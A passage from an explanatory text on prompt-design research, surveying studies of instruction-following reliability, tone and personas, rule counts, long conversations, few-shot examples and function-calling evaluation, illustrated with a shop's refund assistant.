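Their results are less reassuring about single answers. Human markers graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each test set under all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions and mixed for the other 27%. On a set of very hard science questions, 48% had mixed answers. Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence of stability, which is fair for the average score, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. But each customer of the shop gets only one answer. Strict scoring is also appropriate when the shop's own software processes the model's output. If the software accepts only the single word "decline",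 a polite sentence with the same meaning is an error.

Questions with one right answer are also rather unlike a system prompt, which mostly sets requirements for how to answer. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, studied requirements of this type. They started from IFEval, a standard set of 541 requests that a program can check, for example for a text of at least 400 words or one without commas. To each request they added nine close variants:

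- three that only reworded it
- three that added a further, compatible requirement
- three that changed a detail, such as "around 450 words" for "at least 400 words"

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. A model passed a set of ten versions of a request only if it met the requirements, original or changed, in every version. GPT-5, the most reliable, passed 95.9% of the original requests but only 78.4% of the sets of ten. For Llama-3.3-70B the figures were 92.1% and 71.0%, and for the very small Qwen3-0.6B they were 58.0% and 22.2%.

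Scores inevitably fall somewhat when a model has to succeed ten times. If GPT-5 failed each version independently 4.1% of the time, it would pass about 66% of the sets (0.959 to the tenth power). It actually passed 78.4%, so its failures cluster on certain requests. Dong and colleagues also ran each original request ten times unchanged, sampling the output at random. Llama-3.3-70B passed all ten runs for 85.6% of the requests, compared with 71.0% for the ten variants. Random variation between runs therefore seems to explain only about a third of the fall in its score.

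Rewording the prompt lowered pass rates the least. GPT-5 passed 90.4% of the sets of an original prompt and three rewordings, compared with 88.7% when the variants changed details and 86.5% when they added requirements. The type of requirement made a larger difference. Averaged over six strong models, the pass rate for putting a title in double angle brackets fell only from 99% to 96% when all ten versions had to succeed, but it fell from 80% to 39% for answers entirely in capitals and from 93% to 57% for answers in JSON. A developer who needs JSON therefore has a good reason to use constrained decoding instead of a prompt instruction.

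Asking a model does little to identify which requests it will fail to follow. Dong and colleagues asked two Qwen models to rate, from 0 to 9, how confident they were of following a given request, and the ratings predicted success barely better than guessing.

### Tone and personas

Popular advice on prompting includes a lot about politeness. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, the first of a series from the Wharton School, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested some of it on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both now old models. They asked 198 graduate-level science questions 100 times each, beginning either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". Overall, the two openings did about equally well in nearly every comparison. On single questions, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by up to 61 percentage points in one direction and 63 in the other. Chance would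 produce some differences across 198 questions, but not gaps of 60 points over 100 runs. Meincke and colleagues could not explain why politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others.

They also counted how many questions a model got right in all 100 runs, in at least 90, and in at least 51. GPT-4o scored about 17 points lower by the strictest standard than by the loosest, a larger difference than any change of tone made to the overall result. One instruction did help, the sentence in the usual prompt for this test that instructs the model to write "The correct answer is" and then its choice. Without it, the share of questions answered correctly in all 100 runs fell by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini, but the share answered correctly in a majority of runs hardly changed. The instruction made the answers more consistent, or perhaps just easier for a program to read.

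Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, reported that ChatGPT-4o answered 84.8% of their questions correctly when the prompt was very rude and 80.8% when it was very polite. They used 50 questions, so the difference amounts to two questions. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) was much larger, with five models and 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. It found that the effect of tone depended on the model and the language. Llama 3 was the most sensitive, with a range of 11.5%, while the GPT model was less affected by hostile prompts. The shop has no reason to expect much from either "please" or threats of dismissal, so it can write its rules in whatever tone is clearest.

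Personas have a larger effect, both good and bad. A persona is a description of who the assistant is supposed to be, such as "You are a technician with 20 years' experience of kitchen appliances". *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compares pairs of answers from each of six models, one with a persona and one without. The answer with the persona won 66% to 76% of the comparisons on expert depth, but only 22% to 36% on avoiding invented content. Among four Qwen models, the second figure fell steadily as size increased, from 34% to 28%. An assistant with the technician persona might give a customer a detailed but invented explanation of why a kettle leaks.

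Dong and colleagues ran a smaller side test on whether personas affect how well models follow instructions. They tried six system prompts with their sets of ten variants: the default, three personas, a Python programmer, and an encouragement to follow instructions well. The default tended to do best. Some personas cut the share of sets passed by up to 8.2%, and the encouragement didn't improve it. One persona clearly harmed Qwen3-8B's performance but made little or no difference to Llama-3.3-70B's. Three personas are too few to say which kinds are harmful. Still, most deployed assistants have some identity in their system prompt, so developers should test their rules with that text in place.

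### How many rules a model can follow at once

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, describe developers' habit of adding a rule against a bad answer when a test turns one up. They point out that the model may not follow the new rule, and that the new rule may make the old ones harder to follow.

To measure the effect of the number of rules alone, a researcher has to keep the task the same while adding rules that don't contradict each other. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) did this with 216 writing tasks and one to ten rules about such things as length, required words and punctuation. On all ten models, most of them from 2024, the all-rules rate (the share of answers that break no rule) fell steadily as rules were added, while the compliance rate for single rules fell much less. A simple formula based only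 on the number of rules used results with up to nine rules to predict the all-rules rate for ten, with an average error of 3 points. About 500 test answers were enough to fit the formula.

Harada and colleagues also compared checking the answers with programs and with GPT-4o as judge. With ten rules, the programs found that 21% of the answers met all of them, while GPT-4o put the share at 66%. Hua and colleagues had found a judge more accurate than crude scoring, but their judge only had to decide whether an answer matched a known solution, not count words and check ten rules in one text. A shop that has a model grade its assistant could easily overestimate, by a wide margin, how often the assistant follows its instructions.

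Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, went up to 160 rules, with newer models. Each prompt asked for a short essay on a harmless topic. Five rules were always present: a range for the number of words, an exact number of paragraphs, a given first word, a given closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest named words that the essay had to contain or avoid. Eliav wrote the rules in four formats (plain text, Markdown with headings and bullets, flowing prose, and a table) and put them either in the system prompt or in the user's message. With 20 essays for every combination, each model wrote 960, and a program checked them all. Each figure here is the all-rules rate over 160 essays:

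| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.938 | 0.750 | 0.238 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.919 | 0.825 | 0.312 | 0.019 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.850 | 0.594 | 0.119 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 0.725 | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 0.588 | 0.350 | 0.094 | 0.006 |

With 120 and 160 rules, no model wrote a single essay that met them all.

If errors were independent and all rules equally hard, 80 rules would be like eight groups of ten, and Claude Sonnet 5 would meet all of them with a probability of

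0.938⁸ ≈ 0.60

At ten rules, the measured rate of perfect essays was 0.938, which corresponds to an error on about one rule in 160. If errors were independent and stayed that rare, the rate would be 0.88 at 20 rules and 0.77 at 40. The measured rates were 0.75 and 0.238, and none of the 160 essays written with 80 rules was perfect. Independent errors would have to affect roughly one rule in 20 or more to produce that last result, so adding rules made the individual rules harder to follow.

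The five permanent rules are harder than the added ones, and they make up half of the set at ten rules but only a sixteenth at 80. The prediction of 0.60 is therefore probably too low, and the true gap even wider. Eliav also scored the five permanent rules separately and found the same collapse. Models that usually met these five rules alongside five others no longer met all of them alongside 75 others. This may be the most worrying result for a developer, because a new rule about product photos can weaken an old one about refunds.

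Eliav does not report checking whether every set of 80 rules can be met in one short essay. Gemini 3.5 Flash met all 80 three times and Qwen 27B once, so at least some sets were possible, but a few of the failures may have been unavoidable. A model with no perfect answers may also have followed as many as 94% of the rules, since at that rate independent errors would leave fewer than one answer in 100 perfect.

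None of the four formats was best overall. For three of the models, the compliance rate with Markdown stayed within about 2 points of the rate with plain text at every number of rules. Qwen 35B did better with plain text, by almost 5 points at 160 rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse with prose and tables from 40 rules on, losing 18 points with prose at 40. In many of these cases, it wrote only what looked like the end of a private check of the rules instead of an essay.

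The position of the rules mattered at least as much. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised the compliance rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 6.6 points and that of Qwen 35B by 5.1. The same change lowered Gemini's rate by 8.7 points and Qwen 27B's by 1.8, and made no measurable difference for Claude Sonnet 5. A developer who changes supplier would have to retest the position.

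An earlier test, IFScale, gave models up to 500 rules, each requiring a business report to contain a certain word. According to the review by Kutomanov, the best of 20 models followed only 68% of the rules when given all 500. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, declined in different ways as rules were added. Some, such as OpenAI's o3, were nearly perfect up to a certain number of rules and then got worse quickly, while others got worse from the start. Most errors were omissions. With 150 to 200 rules, models failed most often on those near the end of the list, so a developer who always adds new rules at the bottom may be putting them in the worst place.

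Kutomanov's own experiment, from October 2026, tries to express a model's limit as a single number. The rules have to be as uniform as possible for this, so each one tells the model to replace a certain word with another in a text without meaning. One rule can't make another harder to satisfy, and every place where a word should change is a separate trial with one right outcome. Kutomanov collected 642,430 such trials from 2,958 requests and fitted a statistical model that estimates the chance of a correct replacement from the number of rules, the length of the text, the position of the word, the position of the rule in the list and the share of words that need replacing. The capacity is then the number of rules N that solves

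P(correct replacement | N rules) = 0.95

The answer was about 37 or 38 rules, or 18 to 19 when every word in the text had to be replaced. This result applies to GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, so the method is more interesting than the figure. Even 37 rules is not a safe number, because if each came up once, only about 15% of the model's answers would be free of errors.

Kutomanov's rules don't interfere with each other, so conflict can't explain the decline as their number grows. In ordinary prompts, conflict probably adds to the decline. Elder and colleagues call two rules a soft conflict if following both is difficult but possible, for example "write at least 300 words" and "do not repeat any word". The shop's prompt contains a mild soft conflict, because the assistant must be brief but also name the item, state the amount and ask for confirmation.

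Elder and colleagues gave open models two to ten rules at a time. The compliance rate of Llama-3.3-70B, the best of them, fell from 88% with two rules to 66% with ten. For each pair of rules, they had the model write several answers and counted how often it broke at least one of the two. They added up these failures over all pairs and divided by the number of rules to get a conflict score, which rose on average from 0.24 with two rules to 2.03 with ten.

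The rise looks dramatic, but it follows almost entirely from the definition. With k rules, each rule belongs to k − 1 pairs, and dividing the average scores by k − 1 gives between 0.22 and 0.24 every time. A typical pair was no harder in a long list than in a short one. There were simply more pairs. Better evidence comes from prompts with the same number of rules, where higher scores went with lower compliance. The correlation was −0.79 for two rules and −0.37 for ten, measured after the model had revised its answers. Even this doesn't isolate conflict, because a rule that is hard on its own also raises the score of every pair it belongs to. As a warning sign the score can still be useful, since a developer can compute it before and after adding a rule. (Outright contradictions, such as a customer's request against a system rule, are a separate problem.)

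### Rules in a long conversation

In all these tests, the model receives its rules and answers once, but the shop's assistant has to follow its rules throughout a conversation, as more and more text accumulates after the system prompt.

Kutomanov's review describes several tests of this. In MMMT-IF, from 2024, users asked questions about images over 20 rounds and occasionally added a requirement for all later answers, up to six in total. Averaged over three models of that time, the compliance rate fell from 81% in the first round to 64% in the last. SEQUOR, from 2026, uses requirements from real conversations and runs for 50 rounds. With a single requirement, accuracy fell by more than 11% from the first round to the last. With several, it fell by more than 38%, and by more than 40% when the user added them one at a time. When the user replaced a requirement halfway through, accuracy returned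 to its initial level but then declined faster than before. A model scored the answers in SEQUOR, so the absolute accuracy levels may be too high.

In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in conversations that continued until the model failed three rounds in a row. A simulated user added, dropped and changed requirements, switched topics and returned to old ones. GPT-5 did best. Its conversations lasted 19 rounds on average, and it met every requirement in 14 of them, compared with 11 for the next best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, and about 4 for the weakest models. GPT-5 met 89% of the individual requirements, but met all of them in only 73% of its rounds. Both percentages are somewhat low by design, since every conversation ends with three failures. Across the models, performance dropped most steeply around the fourth and eleventh rounds.

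GPT-5's longest run of fully correct rounds averaged just under nine. A refund may take only four or five rounds, and real customers don't usually keep changing the format of the answers. But a shop that wants its assistant to hold long conversations should test it on them, because good first replies are weak evidence of how it will do on the twentieth.

Repeating the rules improves compliance. In MMMT-IF, adding a copy of all the requirements at the end of the input raised the compliance rate by 22 points on average, so part of the difficulty was finding requirements scattered through the conversation. In a 2026 study by Mittal, which Kutomanov also reviews, repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt in many cases brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%. The shop's software can add a short reminder after the customer's latest message, which makes each request only slightly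 longer and more expensive. It also seems sensible to limit the reminder to a few important rules, given what happens with 80 rules.

Length has other effects when a developer fills the prompt with reference material, such as a product catalogue. In a second experiment, Eliav gave the models invented facts in texts of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens and asked about them. Up to 64,000 tokens, all five models found nearly every fact in every format. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 38% of the facts in plain text but 82% to 87% in the other formats. At the longest length, Claude Sonnet 5 did best with plain text, so again no format was best in every case. The models never invented a fact that was missing from the text. Instead, many refused to answer. When a question contained a false statement that the model should have corrected, Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused with the shortest text but refused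 90% of the time at 128,000 tokens. A shop's assistant might therefore stop helping customers as the catalogue grows, even though it breaks none of its rules.

### Rules that apply only some of the time

In tests with many rules, almost every rule applies to every answer, whereas most rules in a real system prompt apply only in certain situations. The shop's confirmation rule matters only when a customer is discussing a refund, and a rule about delivery abroad matters only for customers abroad. Even if a prompt has 80 rules, no more than five or six may apply to a single reply. Eliav's result of zero at 80 rules therefore doesn't mean that every answer from such an assistant will contain a mistake.

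On the other hand, the model has to work out which rules apply, which the tests mostly don't measure. They also don't establish how much the rules that don't apply interfere. In Kutomanov's experiment, GPT-4o mini could handle about twice as many rules in the reference setting as when every word in the text called for a replacement. This suggests that the number of times a model has to apply its rules matters as well as the length of the list. However, replacing words in a meaningless text is very different from handling refunds, and the comparison comes from a single old model.

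AgentIF, a 2025 test covered in the same review, is closer to practice because it uses instructions from real applications, with long system prompts, if-then conditions and function descriptions. The best model followed all the instructions in fewer than 30% of cases. Models had the most trouble with the requirements in function descriptions and with complicated conditions, even though only some conditional rules apply at any one time.

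Test rules are also arbitrary. A test might require an essay that contains "lantern" and avoids "river", which no customer needs and a model's training doesn't make likely. Many of a shop's rules require what a well-trained assistant would tend to do anyway, such as being polite or stating the amount of a refund, so assistants probably follow them more reliably than the tests suggest. The 30-day limit is more like a test rule, because a model can't infer from a leaking kettle that the limit is 30 days instead of 40.

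A deployed assistant has to solve the customer's problem while it follows the rules. Mittal combined requirements on form with tasks of increasing difficulty and found that compliance fell by 2% to 21%. Compliance with prohibitions hardly fell, but compliance with requirements for the end of an answer fell by up to 50%. Requirements on form can also reduce accuracy, and one of them cut a model's accuracy on a set of school arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. This evidence suggests that a rule like "never promise a delivery date" is fairly robust, but that one like "end by asking the customer to confirm" is fragile and the shop should test it on difficult complaints as well as simple ones.

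## Experiments on adding examples

Instead of describing a good request for confirmation, the shop can put a few of them into the prompt. To see how much examples help, Brown and colleagues ran GPT-3 in 2020 on many tests with no examples, with one, and with a larger number. Three of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Test | No examples | One example | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
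| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |

On LAMBADA, a prompt without examples doesn't indicate that exactly one word should follow, so the model also gives some probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank exercises, each followed by an arrow and the missing word. One example made GPT-3 worse, perhaps because it needed several to recognise the pattern, but a longer series raised its score by 10 points. The examples in this test mostly showed the model what form the answer should take. In the two question tests, the examples can't have supplied the facts, since each asked about something else. They must have helped the model to use what it had learned in training, or to put it in the short form that the scoring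 required.

### Whether the answers have to be right

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether the examples in a prompt need correct answers to teach a model a task. They used six language models, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3's 175 billion. They gave each model 16 examples of a classification or multiple-choice task and replaced each example's answer with one drawn at random from the permitted answers. Scores fell by no more than about 5 points, and on average by 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Most models still did much better with random answers than with no examples.

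Other changes hurt performance more. When the team replaced the real inputs with unrelated sentences, most models' scores fell by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the permitted answers with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under the usual way of prompting. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show what the inputs look like, which answers are available and how both are laid out. The models could apparently already match answers to inputs.

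That is plausible for film reviews, because any model trained on the web has learned that "a wonderful film" is praise. It's much less plausible for a refund limit of 30 days. Random answers are also a mild test, because with two possible labels they are right half the time and so don't point consistently to any other task.

A team at Google used a harsher test in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). They reversed every label in the prompt, so each positive review was marked "negative", but scored the models against the true labels. A model that ignores the examples keeps its score, while one that follows them scores far below 50%. GPT-3's accuracy fell only to the level of guessing. The accuracy of a later OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the reversed labels. The larger models also learned to use the labels "foo"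 and "bar", which give no hint of their meaning, and gained more from additional examples than the smaller models did.

The number of examples matters too. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that reversing the labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse at the largest number of examples tested. Small models still have difficulty with reversal. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that small models gave the reversed label for about 52% of film reviews, which is close to chance.

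In the Google experiments, fine-tuning on instructions made the company's own model, PaLM, better at learning the labels "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest version. But the fine-tuned versions never fell below guessing on reversed labels, whereas the plain ones fell as low as 31%. These are old models, but the result suggests some caution about labels that give ordinary words a special meaning. If the shop marks an order "closed" when it is still awaiting payment, a few examples may not override the word's ordinary meaning. A made-up code such as "R2" would avoid this problem because it has no ordinary meaning.

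### Order and balance

In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and asked it to classify new ones. Changing only the order of the four examples could raise accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

They traced much of this to the model's tendency to repeat the most frequent answer in the examples and to favour answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and a final negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half were positive. In a test of factual recall, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, when only 24.7% should have. The shop's 3-shot prompt avoids the first problem by including each of its three answers once, but the last one is "issue the refund". A model that favours the last answer would tend to issue too many refunds,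 which would cost the shop more than overusing either of the other answers.

Zhao and colleagues also found a cheap correction. They gave the model the same examples followed by "N/A" in place of a review, which ought to produce an even split. In one case it produced 61.8% positive and 38.2% negative. The correction divides every later probability by these values. Suppose a real review gets 55% positive and 45% negative:

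positive: 0.55 / 0.618 ≈ 0.89

negative: 0.45 / 0.382 ≈ 1.18

The corrected answer is negative. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 points, but it requires the model's probabilities, which a developer doesn't have if the supplier returns only text.

No order of examples seems to work well in general. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The orders' scores on the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3 had a correlation of just 0.05 with their scores on the largest GPT-3.

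Newer models are less sensitive to the order of their examples. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each and measured accuracy on 500 test questions per dataset. Across 15 models, changing the order gave an average standard deviation of 2.0 points, and changing the examples themselves gave 2.3. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of ten orders would be about 6 points apart. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. The team could find a nearly optimal order by trying 64 to 128 orders on about 250 test cases, but the best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than average for another.

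For the largest models, the effect may be smaller still. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) deals with models' tendency to favour options in certain positions in multiple-choice questions. Adding five examples made this tendency worse in DeepSeek-V3.2 and some smaller models, but hardly changed it in DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.2.

### Examples and instructions inside the model

Researchers have also looked for the mechanisms behind these effects. An attention layer has many heads, each of which moves information between positions in its own way. Some are induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and make it more likely to come next. If a prompt contains "-> decline", such a head would raise the probability of "decline" after the next arrow.

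Copying can't be the whole explanation. After "Japan: Tokyo" and "France: Paris", a model continues "Egypt:" with "Cairo", a word that appears nowhere in the prompt. Some heads therefore seem to carry a compact representation of the task itself. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, used an existing method to extract it:

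1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples and record the average output of every head at the last token.
2. Run it on prompts in which the answers have been shuffled, so that the examples no longer show the task.
3. During these runs, replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how much the right answer gains in probability.
4. Add up the average outputs of the 20 heads with the largest effect.

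The sum is a function vector. When researchers add it to the model's internal values about a third of the way through the layers, the model can often perform the task without a usable example in the prompt.

Davidson and colleagues then extracted vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city", for about 50 simple tasks. In the best models, these vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20% to above 50%. But they came mostly from different heads. Of the top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples, Llama models with 3 billion weights shared seven and those with 8 billion shared four. (Two random sets would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap isn't an accident either.)

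Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which supports the common practice of combining instructions with examples. But for some models, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the benefit may come from steering the model more strongly. Vectors from examples also worked in models without fine-tuning, but vectors from instructions worked much better after fine-tuning. This fits the history of GPT-3, which followed examples before anyone had trained it to follow instructions.

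### When the model can already do the task

For problems that take several steps, developers often write examples that show the working as well as the answer. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this still helps. They ran Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, two Gemma 2 models and Ministral-8B. The problems came from two standard tests, GSM8K (1,319 school arithmetic problems) and MATH (5,000 competition problems). Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, and some also included up to eight worked examples.

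On GSM8K, the zero-shot prompt did best once the team scored the number in the box. Examples had seemed to help at first because the standard scoring program took the last number in the text as the answer, and models without examples often wrote something after the box. Hua and colleagues found the same kind of scoring problem with prompt templates. Across six established ways of choosing examples, plus random choice, the few-shot prompts mostly did no better than the zero-shot prompt. Where one did better, the difference was around 0.2 points.

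Better examples, written by the stronger models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, only sometimes gave better results than the zero-shot prompt. Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" mostly did little harm, so the models were probably ignoring much of the examples' content. Only weak or old models, such as Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights and Llama 2 with 7 billion, got clearly better at solving the problems themselves.

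Adding examples to a prompt can change many answers without changing average accuracy. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, about 86% accuracy either way. It got only 91 problems wrong both times, so the examples corrected 92 answers and made 91 correct answers wrong. A developer who adds examples to fix one failure should therefore rerun the cases that used to work.

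Outside mathematics, the benefit depends heavily on the task. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tested 12 open models on classifying Ukrainian texts. Examples raised accuracy by an average of 24 points for news topics, but by only 3.4 points for the outcomes of court cases, where Ovcharov had to cut each example to 300 characters. Part of the gain on news probably came from showing the models how to format their answers, since one Mistral model got only 6.9% right without examples, worse than choosing at random among the seven topics.

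Llama 3.3, the largest model, with 70 billion weights, did slightly worse with examples on both tasks. Ovcharov blocked its attention to the examples, saw accuracy on news rise from 55.9% to 59.3%, and concluded that the examples actively harm this model. The test had only 204 news items, so the rise amounts to seven more correct answers. Without examples, the model scored 58.3%, two correct answers fewer than with its attention blocked.

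Examples help most when they contain something the model could not otherwise know. *MatheMagic* (2025) describes a test with altered arithmetic, in which the model must infer the new rule from solved problems. Without examples, models scored about 20%, the share of problems for which ordinary arithmetic also gave the right answer. GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano improved steadily up to about 32 examples and then levelled off. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights showed no clear improvement. The shop's arbitrary refund limit is closer to this test than to school arithmetic.

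### Hundreds of examples

Current models can fit hundreds or thousands of examples in a prompt, far more than GPT-3 could. According to *AdapShot* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2024 that hundreds of examples brought substantial gains, and Bertsch and colleagues found continued gains in 2025, particularly for tasks with many possible labels.

The gains are uneven. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), the researchers gave Qwen2.5-72B either 128 or 1,024 randomly chosen examples:

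| Dataset | 128 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 61.6% | 55.1% |
| HellaSwag (choose the best ending) | 86.6% | 77.6% |
| Break (split a question into steps) | 36.7% | 42.1% |
| SMCalFlow (turn a request into program code) | 38.2% | 52.7% |

Results improved on the two datasets that require answers in a special notation, which a model can hardly guess, and got worse on the two that require judgements it can largely make already. On MNLI, 128 carefully chosen examples produced a score of 77.3%, far higher than 1,024 random examples did.

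Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use long lists of examples differently from other chatbots. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with up to 128 examples in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*. On classification, models without a reasoning mode improved steadily as examples were added. With worked mathematics problems, the same models became unstable and often got worse, while the reasoning models mostly improved. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-14B's geometry score rose from 66.2% with 16 examples to 73.1% with 128, and it wrote 24% less reasoning per problem. With the mode off, it scored 65.8% with 128 examples.

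This doesn't contradict the results of Cheng, Pan and colleagues, who tested models without such a mode and used at most eight examples. The geometry figures also start from 16 examples, so they don't show how much the model gained over a prompt with no examples.

Chung and colleagues found that examples similar to the current question helped on BANKING77, a set of bank customers' queries sorted by purpose, but hurt on mathematics, because problems that look alike can need different methods. The order of examples mattered little in classification when there were many of them, but in mathematics its effect grew with the number of worked examples.

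Other results for reasoning models are modest. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), models predicted a value from example rows of a data table. Going from 8 to 512 rows improved GPT-5-mini by about 4.7% and o3-mini by only 1.8%, and o3-mini got worse between 64 and 512. The researchers' own model, further trained on this type of task, improved by more than 15%. So how well a model learns from examples in its prompt depends partly on training that the shop doesn't control.

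### Examples in place of fine-tuning

A developer with several hundred solved cases could also use them to fine-tune the model. In 2021, how close prompting with examples came to fine-tuning depended on the task. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues report that GPT-3, given four examples, classified 93.9% of film reviews correctly, compared with 95.0% for a model fine-tuned on the full training set. When sorting questions by type, GPT-3 scored 72.1% and the fine-tuned model 97.4%. Fine-tuning was also more predictable, with a standard deviation across repeated runs that was typically less than one point, whereas the choice and order of examples changed GPT-3's accuracy by more than seven points on one dataset. The gap has narrowed as prompts have become longer in recent years, and Chung and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 in which dozens to hundreds of examples performed about as well as fine-tuning.

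Most of that evidence comes from tasks with short, checkable answers. The example conversations that Askell and colleagues invented also improved an assistant's general conduct, but labellers still preferred the fine-tuned InstructGPT to GPT-3 with only a few-shot prompt. The shop's model has already been fine-tuned in this way, so the shop's examples only need to add what is specific to the shop.

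Examples are quicker to change than weights, but the shop pays to process them with every request. Ovcharov's few-shot prompts were five to eight times as long as the zero-shot ones. If the shop adds 100 sample conversations of 150 tokens each, its software has to send 15,000 extra tokens whenever a customer writes. With 10,000 refund conversations a month and five requests in each, that comes to 750 million tokens a month. A system can store the computation for a fixed block of examples and reuse it. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) combines such a block with a few examples chosen to resemble the current message. This method cut the computation by up to a factor of ten and did at least as well as the best other selection method.

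### What examples control, and what comes with them

Examples are still most useful for setting the format of answers, but they also influence length and style. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a model with 5 billion weights to which mathematics beyond primary school was new. Solved problems in the prompt made its answers shorter and more like the examples, but didn't enable it to solve the harder problems. The shop can use this effect when it wants a certain tone, since a model can imitate two good replies to an angry customer more easily than it can follow an instruction to be "warm but professional".

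Examples can also settle borderline cases and introduce a company's own labels. If a policy has a 30-day limit, an example of a 30-day-old order with the right decision shows whether day 30 is within the limit. For a list of 70 complaint categories, a few examples of each would show the boundaries between them, which short definitions often fail to do.

Examples can also mislead a model, because it can copy features of them that the developer never meant as a rule. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) tested six models that had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Liu gave them eight short descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat". When a description of a dog followed, the models preferred "dog" to "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples were split equally between the two labels. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, was 42% accurate when seven of the eight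 labels were "cat" and 0% accurate when all eight were. In one of the smaller models, Liu could recover the right answer from the middle layers almost every time, but the upper layers replaced it.

This behaviour is partly reasonable, because eight identical answers are good evidence that the answer is always "cat". Liu therefore also used five nonsense words as labels. The models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu considers this inconsistent with the Bayesian account of prompting. That seems too strong, since a Bayesian predictor could just as well infer that the answers come from a list of nonsense words.

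Adding a single example can reduce a model's accuracy. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) reports that the first example caused 86% to 100% of the accuracy lost by adding examples in three small models that take both images and text.

Deployed assistants are probably less prone to this copying. Models fine-tuned on instructions still copied heavily when Liu gave them plain text, but with the usual chat template the gap for one Llama model shrank to 18 points. Other model families responded differently, so the template does not reliably prevent copying. If the shop takes its examples from last month's complaints, nine in ten of which ended in a refusal, it should not keep that proportion in the prompt. It should also test the prompt on cases where the correct answer differs from the one in the last example.

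## Experiments on function descriptions

When the customer with the leaking kettle writes to the shop, the model first has to decide whether to call a function at all. If it does, it must choose one and supply the arguments. Once the result comes back, it must either call something else or stop. It makes all four decisions from the descriptions, without seeing the code. Each decision can go wrong on its own, so each needs its own measure:

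| Decision | Example of an error | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to call | refunding a customer who only asked how refunds work | share of cases in which the model calls when a call is due and otherwise doesn't |
| Which function | cancelling an order instead of refunding it | share of calls that go to the right function |
| With what arguments | refunding order 4471 instead of 4417 | share of calls in which every argument matches an accepted answer |
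| When to stop | refunding the kettle twice | number of calls beyond those the task needed |

### Scores on the Berkeley leaderboard

Most published figures come from a test that Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. For single requests, a program parses the model's call into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments, and compares it with an accepted answer. The method works for thousands of functions because none of them has to run. Other parts of BFCL test whether a model abstains when no function fits, and how well it handles longer conversations with simulated services. Patil and colleagues found that the best models excelled at single calls but had trouble with long tasks.

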